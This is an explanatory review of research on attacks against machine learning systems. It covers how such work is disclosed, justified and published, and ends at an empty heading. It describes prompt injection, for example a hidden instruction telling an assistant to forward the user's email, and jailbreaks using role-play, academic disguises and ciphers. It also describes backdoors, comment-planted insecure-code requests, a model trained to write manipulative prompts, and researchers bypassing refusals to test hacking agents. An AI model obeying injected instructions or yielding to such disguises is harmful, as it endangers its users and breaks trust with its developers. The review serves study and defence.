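# Attacks on machine learning systems: how researchers justify, disclose and publish them, and how they are received

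## What is offensive machine learning research, and how are software flaws normally disclosed?

Offensive machine learning research is research whose main result is an attack on a machine learning system, meaning a way to fool it, corrupt it, copy it or get private data out of it. Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, an engineer gives a training procedure many labelled photographs, and the procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting program is called a model. Banks use models to flag fraud, cars use them to read road signs, and chatbots run on large language models, which produce text.

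Many of the people who do this work are academics or company researchers who publish what they find. When they find a flaw in someone else's product, they have to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Software security researchers have faced the same decisions for decades and have fairly settled customs for making them. How well those customs suit machine learning depends on what they are and on the nature of attacks on models.

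### The main kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard classification of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts them by the type of AI, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Researchers call a description of those goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model. The threat model matters because most companies have much less to fear from an attack that requires a full copy of the model's internal numbers than from one that anybody with a web browser can carry out.

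An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that vision models mistook for speed limit signs, and people whose glasses led a system to misidentify them. Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker tampers with the data or the model itself. A spammer might add thousands of junk messages, labelled as legitimate, to a mail filter's training data.

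Two kinds of attack extract information from a model. In model extraction, the attacker copies all or part of a model by querying it. For example, a rival could send a translation service a million sentences and train its own model on the translations. This mostly hurts the company that built the original model. Training data extraction recovers examples the model was trained on, and can hurt people who have never heard of the model. Given the right prompts, a chatbot might print a private person's phone number that appeared in its training text.

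Language models brought two kinds of attack, prompt injection and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is text, placed in material that a language model reads, that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a web page might contain a hidden sentence telling any AI assistant to forward the reader's email to a stranger, when the reader has only asked for a summary of the page. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, and its victim is normally the user. A jailbreak is an input, normally from the user, that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse, such as a role-playing story that draws out instructions for making a weapon.

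Some authors also call machine learning "offensive" when people use it to attack other targets, for example when a language model searches a web browser for security flaws. This use of models has grown fast. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it once found a few a year. This work is a different subject from attacks on models, but it has disrupted the timetable on which researchers disclose flaws of every kind.

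### Models and systems

A model is the trained object that maps inputs to outputs. A system is the whole product around it, with its filters, tools, permissions and users. In the email example, the hidden sentence caused damage because the assistant had permission to send mail. In a product that cannot send mail, the same model would at worst have produced a strange summary. The company might therefore fix the problem without changing the model, by making the assistant ask before it sends anything.

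Authors often describe the target of an attack loosely. Vassilev and colleagues use "ML model" and "algorithm" interchangeably, but note that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure as well as in the model. Readers of any attack paper have to check whether the researchers broke a model on their own computer or a product that people use. Some attacks on AI products also have little to do with machine learning. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) counts as machine learning attacks those that exploit ordinary bugs in the surrounding software to gain access to the machine. The normal disclosure process for software flaws handles such bugs well.

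### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years of software security, people who found a flaw often reported it privately to the vendor or to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a body at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. The public might hear nothing. Private reporting avoids giving criminals a description of the flaw, but a vendor that faces no publicity has little reason to hurry. Some researchers therefore turned to "full disclosure", publishing everything at once, sometimes with working attack code, without warning the vendor. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, when no responsible channel for disclosure exists, finders often feel that going public is the only way to coerce a vendor into acting. Full disclosure puts users at risk because, for a while, they have neither secrecy nor a fix to protect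 them.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. In an early landmark, CERT/CC announced in October 2000 that it would make vulnerability reports public within 45 days, whether or not a patch existed (Menke, 2000, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*). It would publish flaws that it might earlier have withheld, but not exploits. CERT/CC wrote that, in its experience, few people can benefit from an exploit compared with the number harmed by malicious users. One critic objected in *Government Technology* that the delay helped the "bad guys", who did not need 45 days, but conceded that the centre could hardly satisfy both camps.

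The best-known disclosure deadline is Project Zero's, which is 90 days. Its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date, and Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team uses "coordinated disclosure" only for that vendor-timed arrangement, but others also apply the term to disclosure with a deadline. The delays mattered because the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying the same flaws. A fixed date, after which the team would publish whether or not the flaw had been fixed, was meant to make vendors act faster.

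The deadline seems to have worked, at least for Project Zero. By late July 2025 it had applied to 2,131 vulnerabilities. Vendors fixed 95.5 per cent of them in time, and the team disclosed the other 95 without an available patch. One vendor's response became 40 per cent faster over seven years. These are the team's own figures, with no comparison group. Project Zero also concedes that some vendors prioritised its reports over others that carried no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from handling other people's reports more slowly.

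Publishing a flaw after a vendor misses the deadline exposes users to attack. Project Zero defended the practice by arguing that its reports usually describe one link in a longer chain of attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found a flaw of their own. That argument is weaker now. Silvanovich treats the time between a patch and a working exploit as roughly zero, because language models help attackers work backwards from the fix, and a detailed report presumably gives attackers at least as much information as a patch does.

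The response has been to shorten disclosure deadlines. From 2021, Project Zero allowed 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. In 2025 it began a trial of naming the vendor and product within about a week of each report, without technical details (Willis, 2025). In November 2026 it dropped the extra 30 days, so it now publishes 90 days after the report whether or not the flaw has been fixed. That period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's November announcement, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company, which makes the Claude models and reports flaws in other people's software, will cut its own 90-day period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest from January 2027. Anthropic argues that the old periods were based on two assumptions that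 no longer hold, that repairs happen at human speed and that anyone else is unlikely to find the same bug. Both announcements rely on the reporters' own experience, and neither gives a figure for how often others find the same bug.

Governments have also taken up the general practice of vulnerability disclosure. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the UK and the Netherlands have jointly issued advice on setting up disclosure programmes.

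### One flaw, from discovery to publication

As a fictional example, suppose a small company called Larchmere sells Larchmere Scan 4.2, a program that offices use to file scanned documents. The program sets aside 256 bytes of memory for a document's title and copies the title in without checking its length. A longer title overwrites the neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Usually the program crashes, but at worst an attacker can choose the extra bytes so that the computer runs the attacker's own instructions.

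A researcher finds the flaw by feeding the program malformed files until one crashes it. She cuts that file down to the smallest version that still causes the crash, then sends a private report to Larchmere's security address. In it she names the product and version, describes the fault, attaches the file and states that she will publish in 90 days.

She gets no reply for two weeks. On day 15 she reports the flaw to CERT/CC, which forwards the report to the vendor, normally with her name and contact details, and starts its own 45-day disclosure period. It can extend or shorten that period, for example when attackers are already using the flaw or when the fix requires changing an industry standard. CERT/CC may also decline a case, but it takes hers and reaches an engineer at Larchmere.

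The vendor is responsible for validating the report. Its engineer opens the file, reproduces the crash, finds the unchecked copy in the source code and establishes that versions 4.0 to 4.2 all contain it. She also has to judge whether the flaw is a vulnerability or merely a bug. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. This flaw clearly qualifies because it lets an attacker run code.

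Next, the flaw needs a public number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. With that number, a vendor, a maker of scanning tools and a hospital's IT department can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are vendors, who get the first chance to number flaws in their own products. Larchmere is not a CNA, so CERT/CC assigns the identifier, for example CVE-1900-0417. The 1900 marks it as fictitious, a convention from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024).

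CERT/CC also files the flaw under a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of kinds of weakness. The CWE entry describes unchecked copying in general, while the CVE identifier identifies this instance of it in Larchmere Scan. CNAs can also add a severity score, according to *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast with members of the CVE board. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker gets in, whether a user has to do anything, and how much damage follows. Larchmere's flaw needs somebody to open a file but then gives the attacker full control, so it scores 7.8 under version 3.1, which counts as high.

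Anthropic's new deadlines depend on a flaw's severity. Silvanovich rejects that approach for Project Zero, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely an attacker is to find it.

A programmer writes the patch, a line that checks the title's length, in an afternoon, and Larchmere spends the following weeks testing it. On day 60, when CERT/CC's deadline expires, Larchmere releases version 4.3 with an advisory that tells customers which versions are at risk and what to install. CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability note first and the CVE record within 72 hours, because under the 2024 rules the record could not be a flaw's first public disclosure. Customers still have to install the update, and Willis points to an earlier delay, when companies that build a supplier's code into their own products are slow to pass on its fix. On day 90 the researcher publishes her full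 account, perhaps with proof-of-concept code to show that the attack works.

The CVE program, the central catalogue of software flaws, has problems of its own. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role into law after what the article calls a contracting "fiasco" in 2025. By September 2026 the number of CVEs was surging, and *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that outside experts were sceptical of the agency's proposals for better data.

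### What the process assumes

Larchmere's flaw suited the process in several ways that are easy to miss. To begin with, it sat in an identifiable product and version. The CVE Program requires every record to name at least one affected product, and security teams find out whether they are exposed by checking which version they run. Lohn and Hoffman point out that machine learning systems often adapt to each user. A phone's face recognition might accept a deceptive image on one handset and reject it on another, although both began with the same model. (Specialists dispute whether a weakness in a model can have a CVE identifier at all.)

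A flaw in machine learning may have no obvious vendor to notify. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes one such case. The centre had issued a note warning that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's numbers step by step, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The method's inventors had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Even where the vendor is obvious, as with a commercial chatbot, the company may not count the finding as a security matter, and AI companies set their own rules on which reports they accept.

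The engineer could reproduce the failure because the same file crashed the same version every time. Silvanovich makes reproducible reports a condition of Project Zero's strict deadlines. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a jailbreak that works on one attempt can fail on the next. If a vendor tries it twice and it fails, that doesn't show the report was wrong.

Finally, a small, local and complete patch existed. Lohn and Hoffman found nothing comparable for image classifiers in 2022. The winning entry in a competition to harden them against altered images reduced accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, needed extra training on over a billion images, and still failed on the same kinds of alteration more than half the time. Producing a complete repair is harder than delivering one, since a company that runs its model as an online service can often change the model quickly for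 nearly all its customers.

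## What do the papers say about their purpose, their warnings to vendors and their code?

An attack paper is often the only public record of how its authors behaved. Many include an ethics statement or a "broader impact" section, usually a paragraph or two explaining why the authors did the work, whom they warned and what they are releasing. Several research teams have read large numbers of these passages and counted what they contain. The counts cover only what authors chose to write down, so they may not reflect everything the authors did.

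### Eighty papers on language technology

The survey closest to attacks on models is *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), which covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It codes 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models and related software, including defences as well as attacks. The researchers found them by searching the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's main conferences, for "security" together with words such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears. Inversion recovers a text from the numbers a model has computed from it. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024.

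The team looked for each item in a fixed order. To decide whether a paper discussed ethics, they looked for an ethics section, then read the broader impact section, conclusion, limitations and introduction, and finally searched the whole text for "ethic". For coordinated disclosure, they read mostly the same parts, plus the footnotes, then searched for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". For code, they opened the linked online repository. A broken link or a repository with only a readme file did not count as code.

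Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, and 37 per cent mentioned that somebody might misuse the work. Papers on backdoors mentioned misuse most often and papers on adversarial examples least often. None of the 80 reported telling a vendor, and 36 per cent had no usable code. Authors disagreed about whether their work could do harm. Some researchers who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse them, while another team warned that attackers might study its defence to find a way round it.

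The true share of papers without working code is probably higher than 36 per cent, because opening a repository is much easier than running the code in it. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Olszewski and colleagues had earlier spent more than eight person-years checking by hand whether they could reproduce nearly 750 papers on AI in security.

Lent and colleagues estimated that the 80 papers cover more than 35 per cent of the relevant work at the main NLP conferences, which is a respectable sample. But they put the wider field at 2,782 publications, many of them preprints, which they left out because these had not been peer-reviewed. Their search terms also did not include "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), which classifies attacks on language models, found jailbreaks in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192. We can therefore learn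 little from the survey about the kinds of attack that now get the most attention.

### Why none of the 80 reported a warning

In the survey, an author who emailed Google but didn't mention it in the paper would count as a "no" for disclosure. The zero for disclosure therefore doesn't show that 80 teams found flaws in products and kept quiet.

Many of the researchers also had no obvious vendor to warn. Some attacked small models that they had trained themselves. Others attacked BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Meta released years ago and that researchers still use as standard test subjects. Lent and colleagues think attacks on these two models remain candidates for disclosure, since both companies still distribute official versions. They have a point, since Google could add a warning to a download page, but it could not repair the copies that other people have already built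 into their products.

Vendors had also done little to invite reports. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of vendors' disclosure policies, Google and Microsoft were the first companies to say clearly that weaknesses of this sort were in scope, in 2023. Most of the sampled papers appeared in or before 2023.

The more worrying papers tested newer proprietary models, including OpenAI's. These models had an identifiable owner who could change them, but the researchers did not state whether they had told anyone. Lent and colleagues conclude that the norm of coordinated disclosure has not reached NLP. That seems right as a description of what researchers thought a paper should mention, but it is unknown how many of them privately warned a company.

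### How security conferences compare

Security conferences offer a useful comparison, because security researchers have had decades to get used to disclosure. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, examined all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. They found that 257 papers (22 per cent) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, but 839 (73 per cent) did not discuss ethics, which looks worse than the 51 per cent in the language sample.

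The two sets of figures are not really comparable, because Lent and colleagues picked papers that dealt with attacks and defences. Most of the 839 papers offered theory, proofs, better designs or ways of detecting flaws, and neither reported a specific vulnerability nor studied people. We also cannot treat the 22 per cent as a compliance rate, because we do not know how many of the 1,154 teams found a flaw in somebody's product and so had something to disclose. Sri Ramulu and colleagues did not separate machine learning papers from the rest, so we cannot tell from their study whether security researchers follow their usual practice when the target is a model.

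Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with about a fifth of the other 1,038. University review boards have long asked researchers about consent and privacy, but they often have no authority over experiments on software. The share of papers mentioning disclosure also varied by conference, from 16 per cent at ACM CCS to 28 per cent at USENIX Security. CCS was the only one of the four conferences whose call for papers did not mention disclosure that year. That may have lowered its share, although the conferences also publish different mixes of work.

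Three people coded the first 30 papers together, and two then coded in parallel up to the 460th. After that, one person read each paper. The lead author rechecked a random tenth of the total. The team acknowledges that it may have missed ethical discussion that used unfamiliar wording.

A smaller comparison suggests that disclosure depends on whether researchers think they have found a security vulnerability or a privacy problem. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosure as effectively a requirement for security papers that detect vulnerabilities, but only four of the 19 privacy papers in its sample reported it. An attack on a model can be seen either way. A team that gets a chatbot to print a stranger's phone number might see a vulnerability in a product or a finding about privacy, and that may affect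 whether it tells the vendor.

Nearly all these papers date from before USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory in 2025, so the counts mostly describe what people wrote voluntarily. Later counts will be higher but may mean less. Some of the researchers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) expected that too many rules would lead authors to have a language model write their ethics sections.

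### Papers on hacking agents

In other "offensive" research, machine learning does the attacking. In a study revised in 2026, Happe and Cito audited 54 papers on autonomous hacking agents, which are programs that use a language model to look for and exploit flaws in other computers with little human help.

In this group, 57 per cent of the papers recognised that the work had dual use, meaning that it could serve attackers as well as defenders, but only 15 per cent did anything to mitigate the risk. Most authors thought the benefits outweighed the harms. To justify the work, 72 per cent of the papers cited a shortage of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems, or the value of making security testing available to more people. Fifteen per cent argued that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use language models.

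Wider access is an awkward justification for these tools, because a tool that lets a small firm test its network without hiring an expert also lets a criminal with no expertise break into that network. One would expect authors who make this argument to say more about who can get the tool.

Happe and Cito also found that in 17 per cent of the papers the authors had bypassed a model's safeguards without reporting it. Commercial models often refuse to help with hacking, so researchers have to get past the refusals before they can measure how well a model hacks. These authors had in effect found a jailbreak, which would have been the main result of a paper about jailbreaks, but they seem to have regarded it as part of setting up the experiment.

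The categories in this audit and in the survey by Lent and colleagues differ too much for the higher figure for hacking agents, 57 per cent against 37, to show that researchers who build them think harder about misuse. Lent and colleagues coded dual use and misuse separately, and found no paper that discussed dual use. A paper that admits criminals might want its tool could therefore count as dual use in one study and as misuse in the other. "Disclosure" is ambiguous as well. When an agent breaks into a program, the researchers might owe a warning to the program's maker, to the maker of the model whose refusals they evaded, or to both.

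### What authors say attacks are for

The fullest count of stated purposes comes from *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021). It covers the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which required authors to describe the broader impact of their work. The 91 accepted papers on fooling, poisoning and copying models, and on defences against these attacks, contained 88 such statements. In 62 of them, the authors treated robustness, a model's resistance to attack, as good in itself, whatever the model was for. In 23, they named a security harm, most often that somebody might use the published attack. Only five discussed the ethics of how the research was done.

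Requiring a statement did not make authors think very hard about it. In 58 of the 88 cases, they mostly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Some of the 62 that praised robustness may also have done so only because it is conventional.

Lent and colleagues describe the need to "raise awareness" as the generally accepted justification in their sample. In one of the sampled papers, Cao and colleagues altered syllables in Tibetan text to fool CINO, a model built for languages spoken in China. They wanted to draw attention to the security of models for minority languages. The justification is convincing here because hardly anyone else had looked at this problem. This was the only one of the 80 papers to deal with a language that has very little data. The case is much weaker for another jailbreak of a popular chatbot, whose maker already knows that jailbreaks exist. Lent and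 colleagues add that awareness is of limited use without code, since defenders then have to rebuild the attack before they can test their systems against it.

Other authors attack to test a claim of safety under the worst conditions. People who invent a defence tend to test it against existing attacks, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and look for a way round it. An attack designed for a particular defence in this way is called adaptive. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reported breaking defences from thirteen papers. Its authors told all thirteen teams before publishing, and twelve replied and confirmed that the results were accurate. The authors did not believe that any deployed system relied on these defences, so the inventors had the most at stake. They conceded that their methods might one day break a system in real use, but thought that designers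 of new defences would gain much more than criminals would.

Many papers promise to help defenders, and some take measurable steps to do so. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested ten freely downloadable code-writing models. They asked each model to complete a file in which a comment gave an instruction to write insecure code, as an outsider might do in a shared project. Between 77 and 92 per cent of the completions contained a serious weakness, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for ordinary coding tasks. They acknowledge that this gap overstates the effect of the comment, because the ordinary tasks also offered fewer chances to go wrong. They then measured how many of the insecure completions automatic checkers would catch. The best single checker missed about a third, a finding that a company relying on such a checker could act on.

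A fourth motive is scientific curiosity about how safeguards behave. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) wanted to know whether a chatbot's refusals weaken under persistent pressure. He trained a language model to write manipulative requests and ran it against three commercial models for up to ten rounds per conversation. A panel of three models scored each reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. Models that refused at the start generally kept refusing, with no sign that they gradually weakened. He had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them, and one conversation for each combination of model and request is too few to rank the models.

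Albert and colleagues were interested in attacks intended to protect people from a model, but they hardly ever found that purpose. Such an attack might alter photographs so that a facial recognition system fails to identify the people in them. A more robust system is worse for someone whom the police are tracking unjustly. But the papers' authors took it for granted in 38 of the 88 statements that attackers are bad and defenders good, and they rejected that view in only eight. About a third of the 91 papers had military funding, and the papers' authors generally did not discuss how their funding might affect the impact of the work.

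Anyone can state a good motive, so a stated motive is weak evidence of what an author really wanted. It is easier to check whether the paper does what the motive requires. Breaking thirteen defences and having their inventors confirm it plainly tests those defences. A paper meant to alert the public does rather little for the affected company or for defenders if it gives the company no warning and defenders no code.

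### Why some authors warn nobody

Owiredu-Ashley told none of the three vendors before publishing, and he explains why more openly than most. He says he had identified "no novel technical vulnerability". The requests that worked used disguises that other papers had already described, such as presenting a harmful task as academic research.

In ordinary software security this would be a strange reason. Programmers had known for decades about the type of buffer overflow found in Larchmere Scan, and the researcher reported it because this particular product had one. Jailbreaks are different because changing a single line of code won't remove them, and all three vendors surely know that models can fall for an academic disguise. But they may not know which requests a current model will fully comply with at the first attempt. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 did this twice, once for a fake academic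 abstract and once for a script to flood a network with traffic. An email or two would have been enough to report both examples to Anthropic, which could have added them to its tests, although they would not have let it fix the general problem.

Munir and colleagues give a different reason for not approaching individual vendors. The behaviour was common to independently released models and was not a flaw in one deployed product. CERT/CC faced a similar difficulty with its note on gradient descent, a method that nobody owned, but the models in Munir and colleagues' paper did have publishers. Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers at least try to reach the provider of an open model, by email or by posting on the site that hosts it. The benefit might be small, since the publisher cannot recall copies already downloaded, but users who read the notice could take precautions.

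Lent and colleagues also suggest obstacles to disclosure that authors seldom mention. The NLP community values large experiments, and one researcher with enough computing power can try an attack on dozens of models, but somebody then has to write to each company and answer its questions. The vendor may also have to choose between an expensive retraining and doing nothing. When researchers found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of images, its makers took it offline, but companies that had already trained models on it had to decide whether to retrain them or accept the risk. Lent and colleagues think disclosure is still worthwhile in such cases, since people can only decide whether to accept a risk if they know about it.

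Some authors would report a jailbreak if they knew where to send it. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, many vendors offer no official way to report one. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes its authors' attempts to report an attack they considered new, in which they jailbroke commercial models by putting requests into cipher. They submitted a form to OpenAI and sent a full transcript to its support staff, who thanked them and passed the findings on. They also wrote to safety researchers whose addresses they had found on Anthropic's papers, and one replied.

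This statement and Owiredu-Ashley's are six months apart and concern some of the same companies. The team here thought its attack was new and went to considerable trouble to report it, while Owiredu-Ashley thought his were old and reported nothing. Both therefore seem to accept that researchers have a duty to warn vendors only about new attacks. *REPRO* (2026), which presents a program that searches automatically for jailbreaks, follows nearly the same rule. Its authors will give any affected vendor the relevant attacks on request, and they plan to notify vendors before submitting future papers if the results include attack structures that nobody has reported before. But a vendor has to notice the paper before it can make a request, and it could easily miss one among the hundreds on jailbreaks.

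*PrompTrend* (2025) followed the software custom more closely. It collected attacks on language models from public sources, tried them on nine commercial models and gave each a severity score. If an attack scored 80 or more, it told the relevant vendors within 48 hours and waited 90 days before documenting the attack publicly, roughly the timetable that Project Zero made familiar. That timetable suits these attacks less well than it suits a secret flaw in a browser, because anyone who followed the same public sources could presumably have found many of the attacks during those 90 days.

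### What they release and what they hold back

Authors decide separately what to do with their code and data, and recent statements show little agreement. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes a privacy attack that used language model agents to identify people in a set of interviews Anthropic had published. Its author reported the problem to the company's privacy team and to the researchers who maintain the data.

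| Paper | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* | An outline of the method | Code, detailed prompts, identifying information |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Evaluation code, the attacking model, logs and scores | The prompts that worked, two of the five harmful tasks |
| *REPRO* | The program that generates attacks | The full collection of attacks it found |
| Munir and colleagues | Test prompts, the models' outputs, all code | Nothing mentioned |

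Two of these papers describe attacks that they consider easy, but only one releases everything. Munir and colleagues argue that their attack takes little specialised knowledge, so a full release adds little to the danger, and that it gives defenders something to work with. The privacy attack's author thinks motivated people could easily discover it, and treats this as a reason both to publish the finding and to withhold the prompts, which would make the attack even easier. The decisions may differ because a developer can scan code for weaknesses before using it, while an interviewee whom a stranger has identified cannot become anonymous again.

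Owiredu-Ashley withheld his successful prompts because their exact wording could help malicious users without doing much for research. Yet he lists the model that wrote them among his releases, and he had trained it specifically not to refuse to write such prompts. *REPRO* also keeps its collection private but points out that practitioners can use the released program to generate their own. Withholding this material makes sense if the worry is that somebody will copy a known attack on a known model. It does much less against someone with the money and hardware to run the released model or program, who can produce new attacks that no vendor has seen.

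## Do the attacks in papers match what attackers do?

Papers on adversarial examples often open with a claim of practical danger. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) quotes one that calls small alterations to a model's inputs a "major security concern in real-world applications". If that is right, there should be attackers who use such alterations, or at least people with a good reason to.

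### Small changes and knocked-over stop signs

Gilmer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, went looking for people with a good reason. They surveyed papers that proposed defences against adversarial examples and found that well over fifty followed nearly the same rules. An attacker receives an image at random and may alter it only slightly. In mathematical terms, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that

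maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε.

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and L measures how badly the model gets the label wrong. The limit ε keeps the alteration small, ideally too small for anyone to notice.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no real product or service that an attacker could fool only by making a change too small to notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright check while keeping the fight watchable, but he can crop the picture or add a wide border without bothering his viewers. Spammers write their own messages, so they have no original to stay close to. The most common example in papers on these attacks was a stop sign with tiny changes that would fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wanted a crash could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge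 of machine learning and works in any light. Car makers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows them down.

The rules also made some defences look better than they were. The best defence at the time for a standard set of handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within the limit on δ. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the limit and altered only the background, which left each digit easy to read, and the defended model failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, typically within about six tries. Many defences also made the model less accurate on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until the model misclassifies one.

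Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this. He had helped introduce the small-change problem as a toy problem that was easy to measure, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder ones, though they mostly have not. He argued that a count of a model's errors is a poor guide to its security, which depends on whether attackers can easily find some of those errors and repeat them. He also defended work on small changes as basic research that might have implications for security later. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't support the claim of present danger that many of the papers opened with.

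### What attackers could do and what they have done

A declared threat model describes what an attacker could do, while an observed threat model describes what attackers have done, based on evidence such as logs and incident reports. For example, a paper might declare that the attacker knows every number inside a bank's fraud model, but the bank's records might show that thieves know nothing about the model and just keep trying small payments until one goes through. A declared threat model can be worth studying even if no such attacker exists yet, but a company deciding where to spend this year's security budget mostly needs an observed one.

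In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared the attacks in research papers with what attackers do. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most increase a model's error, and many published attacks compute one. The team, which included researchers from Meta and two security companies, read 88 papers on attacks and defences from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Two people read each paper independently and then compared notes. Nearly three quarters of the papers mainly presented attacks.

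Of the 88 papers, 89 per cent tested only neural networks, although commercial systems also use simpler methods such as decision trees, some of which have no gradient to compute. Sixty-three per cent used images, and 80 per cent used benchmarks, the standard datasets that researchers use to compare methods. Only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals have an obvious reason to fool a detector. About 20 per cent tested a real system, and that count is generous because it includes very popular free models as well as commercial products. More than a quarter of the papers never mentioned what an attack or a defence would cost.

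The papers' threat models were also hard to compare. Some papers used "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, while others used it for an attacker who has never seen that data. One paper called the second kind of attacker "gray-box". Full knowledge, however defined, has remained a common assumption. In the dataset behind *FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment method, 52 per cent of the published attacks were white-box, although the share was lower for attacks on language models.

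Knowing everything about a model helps an attacker less when the model is only one part of a system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam in four layers. It checks for signs that a program is posting, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally examines the content of the post. Papers usually attack the kind of neural network used in the last layer. Many published attacks rely on sending a model many test inputs quickly to learn about it, but the first layer tends to stop anyone who posts that way. A spammer whose post disappears typically can't tell which layer caught it.

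To find out what attackers had done, the team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The team then turned to a security company whose product examines screenshots of web pages for phishing, in which criminals imitate a real site to steal passwords. For the 40 sites that phishers imitated most, the team collected 9,174 pages that the detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Two researchers looked through these pages and stopped after 4,600, when they had found 100 that might plausibly be adversarial examples.

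The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. Attackers restyled the company's name on 25 of them, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. None of these methods requires computing gradients, and phishers have used similar ones against text-reading software for decades.

However, this search could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks, because it covered only pages the detector was unsure about. If a page had fooled the detector completely, no analyst would have looked at it. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, and a gradient-based change can be invisible. The case study is therefore good evidence that phishers have some success with crude methods, but weak evidence that none of them use anything better. Apruzzese and colleagues concede most of this, writing that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker, and that perhaps real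 attackers do compute gradients but nobody can prove it yet.

Their third case study concerns how researchers measure the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, and the one that had sent the fewest queries won. The winning pair used 320 queries and finished on the last of 42 days, while one person working alone used 608 and had finished by day 12. A criminal would probably prefer the second result, since phishing pages don't stay useful for long, but a paper that counted only queries would rate it as taking nearly twice the effort. The competition recorded calendar days, not hours of work, so the actual difference in effort is unknown.

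### How practitioners received the research

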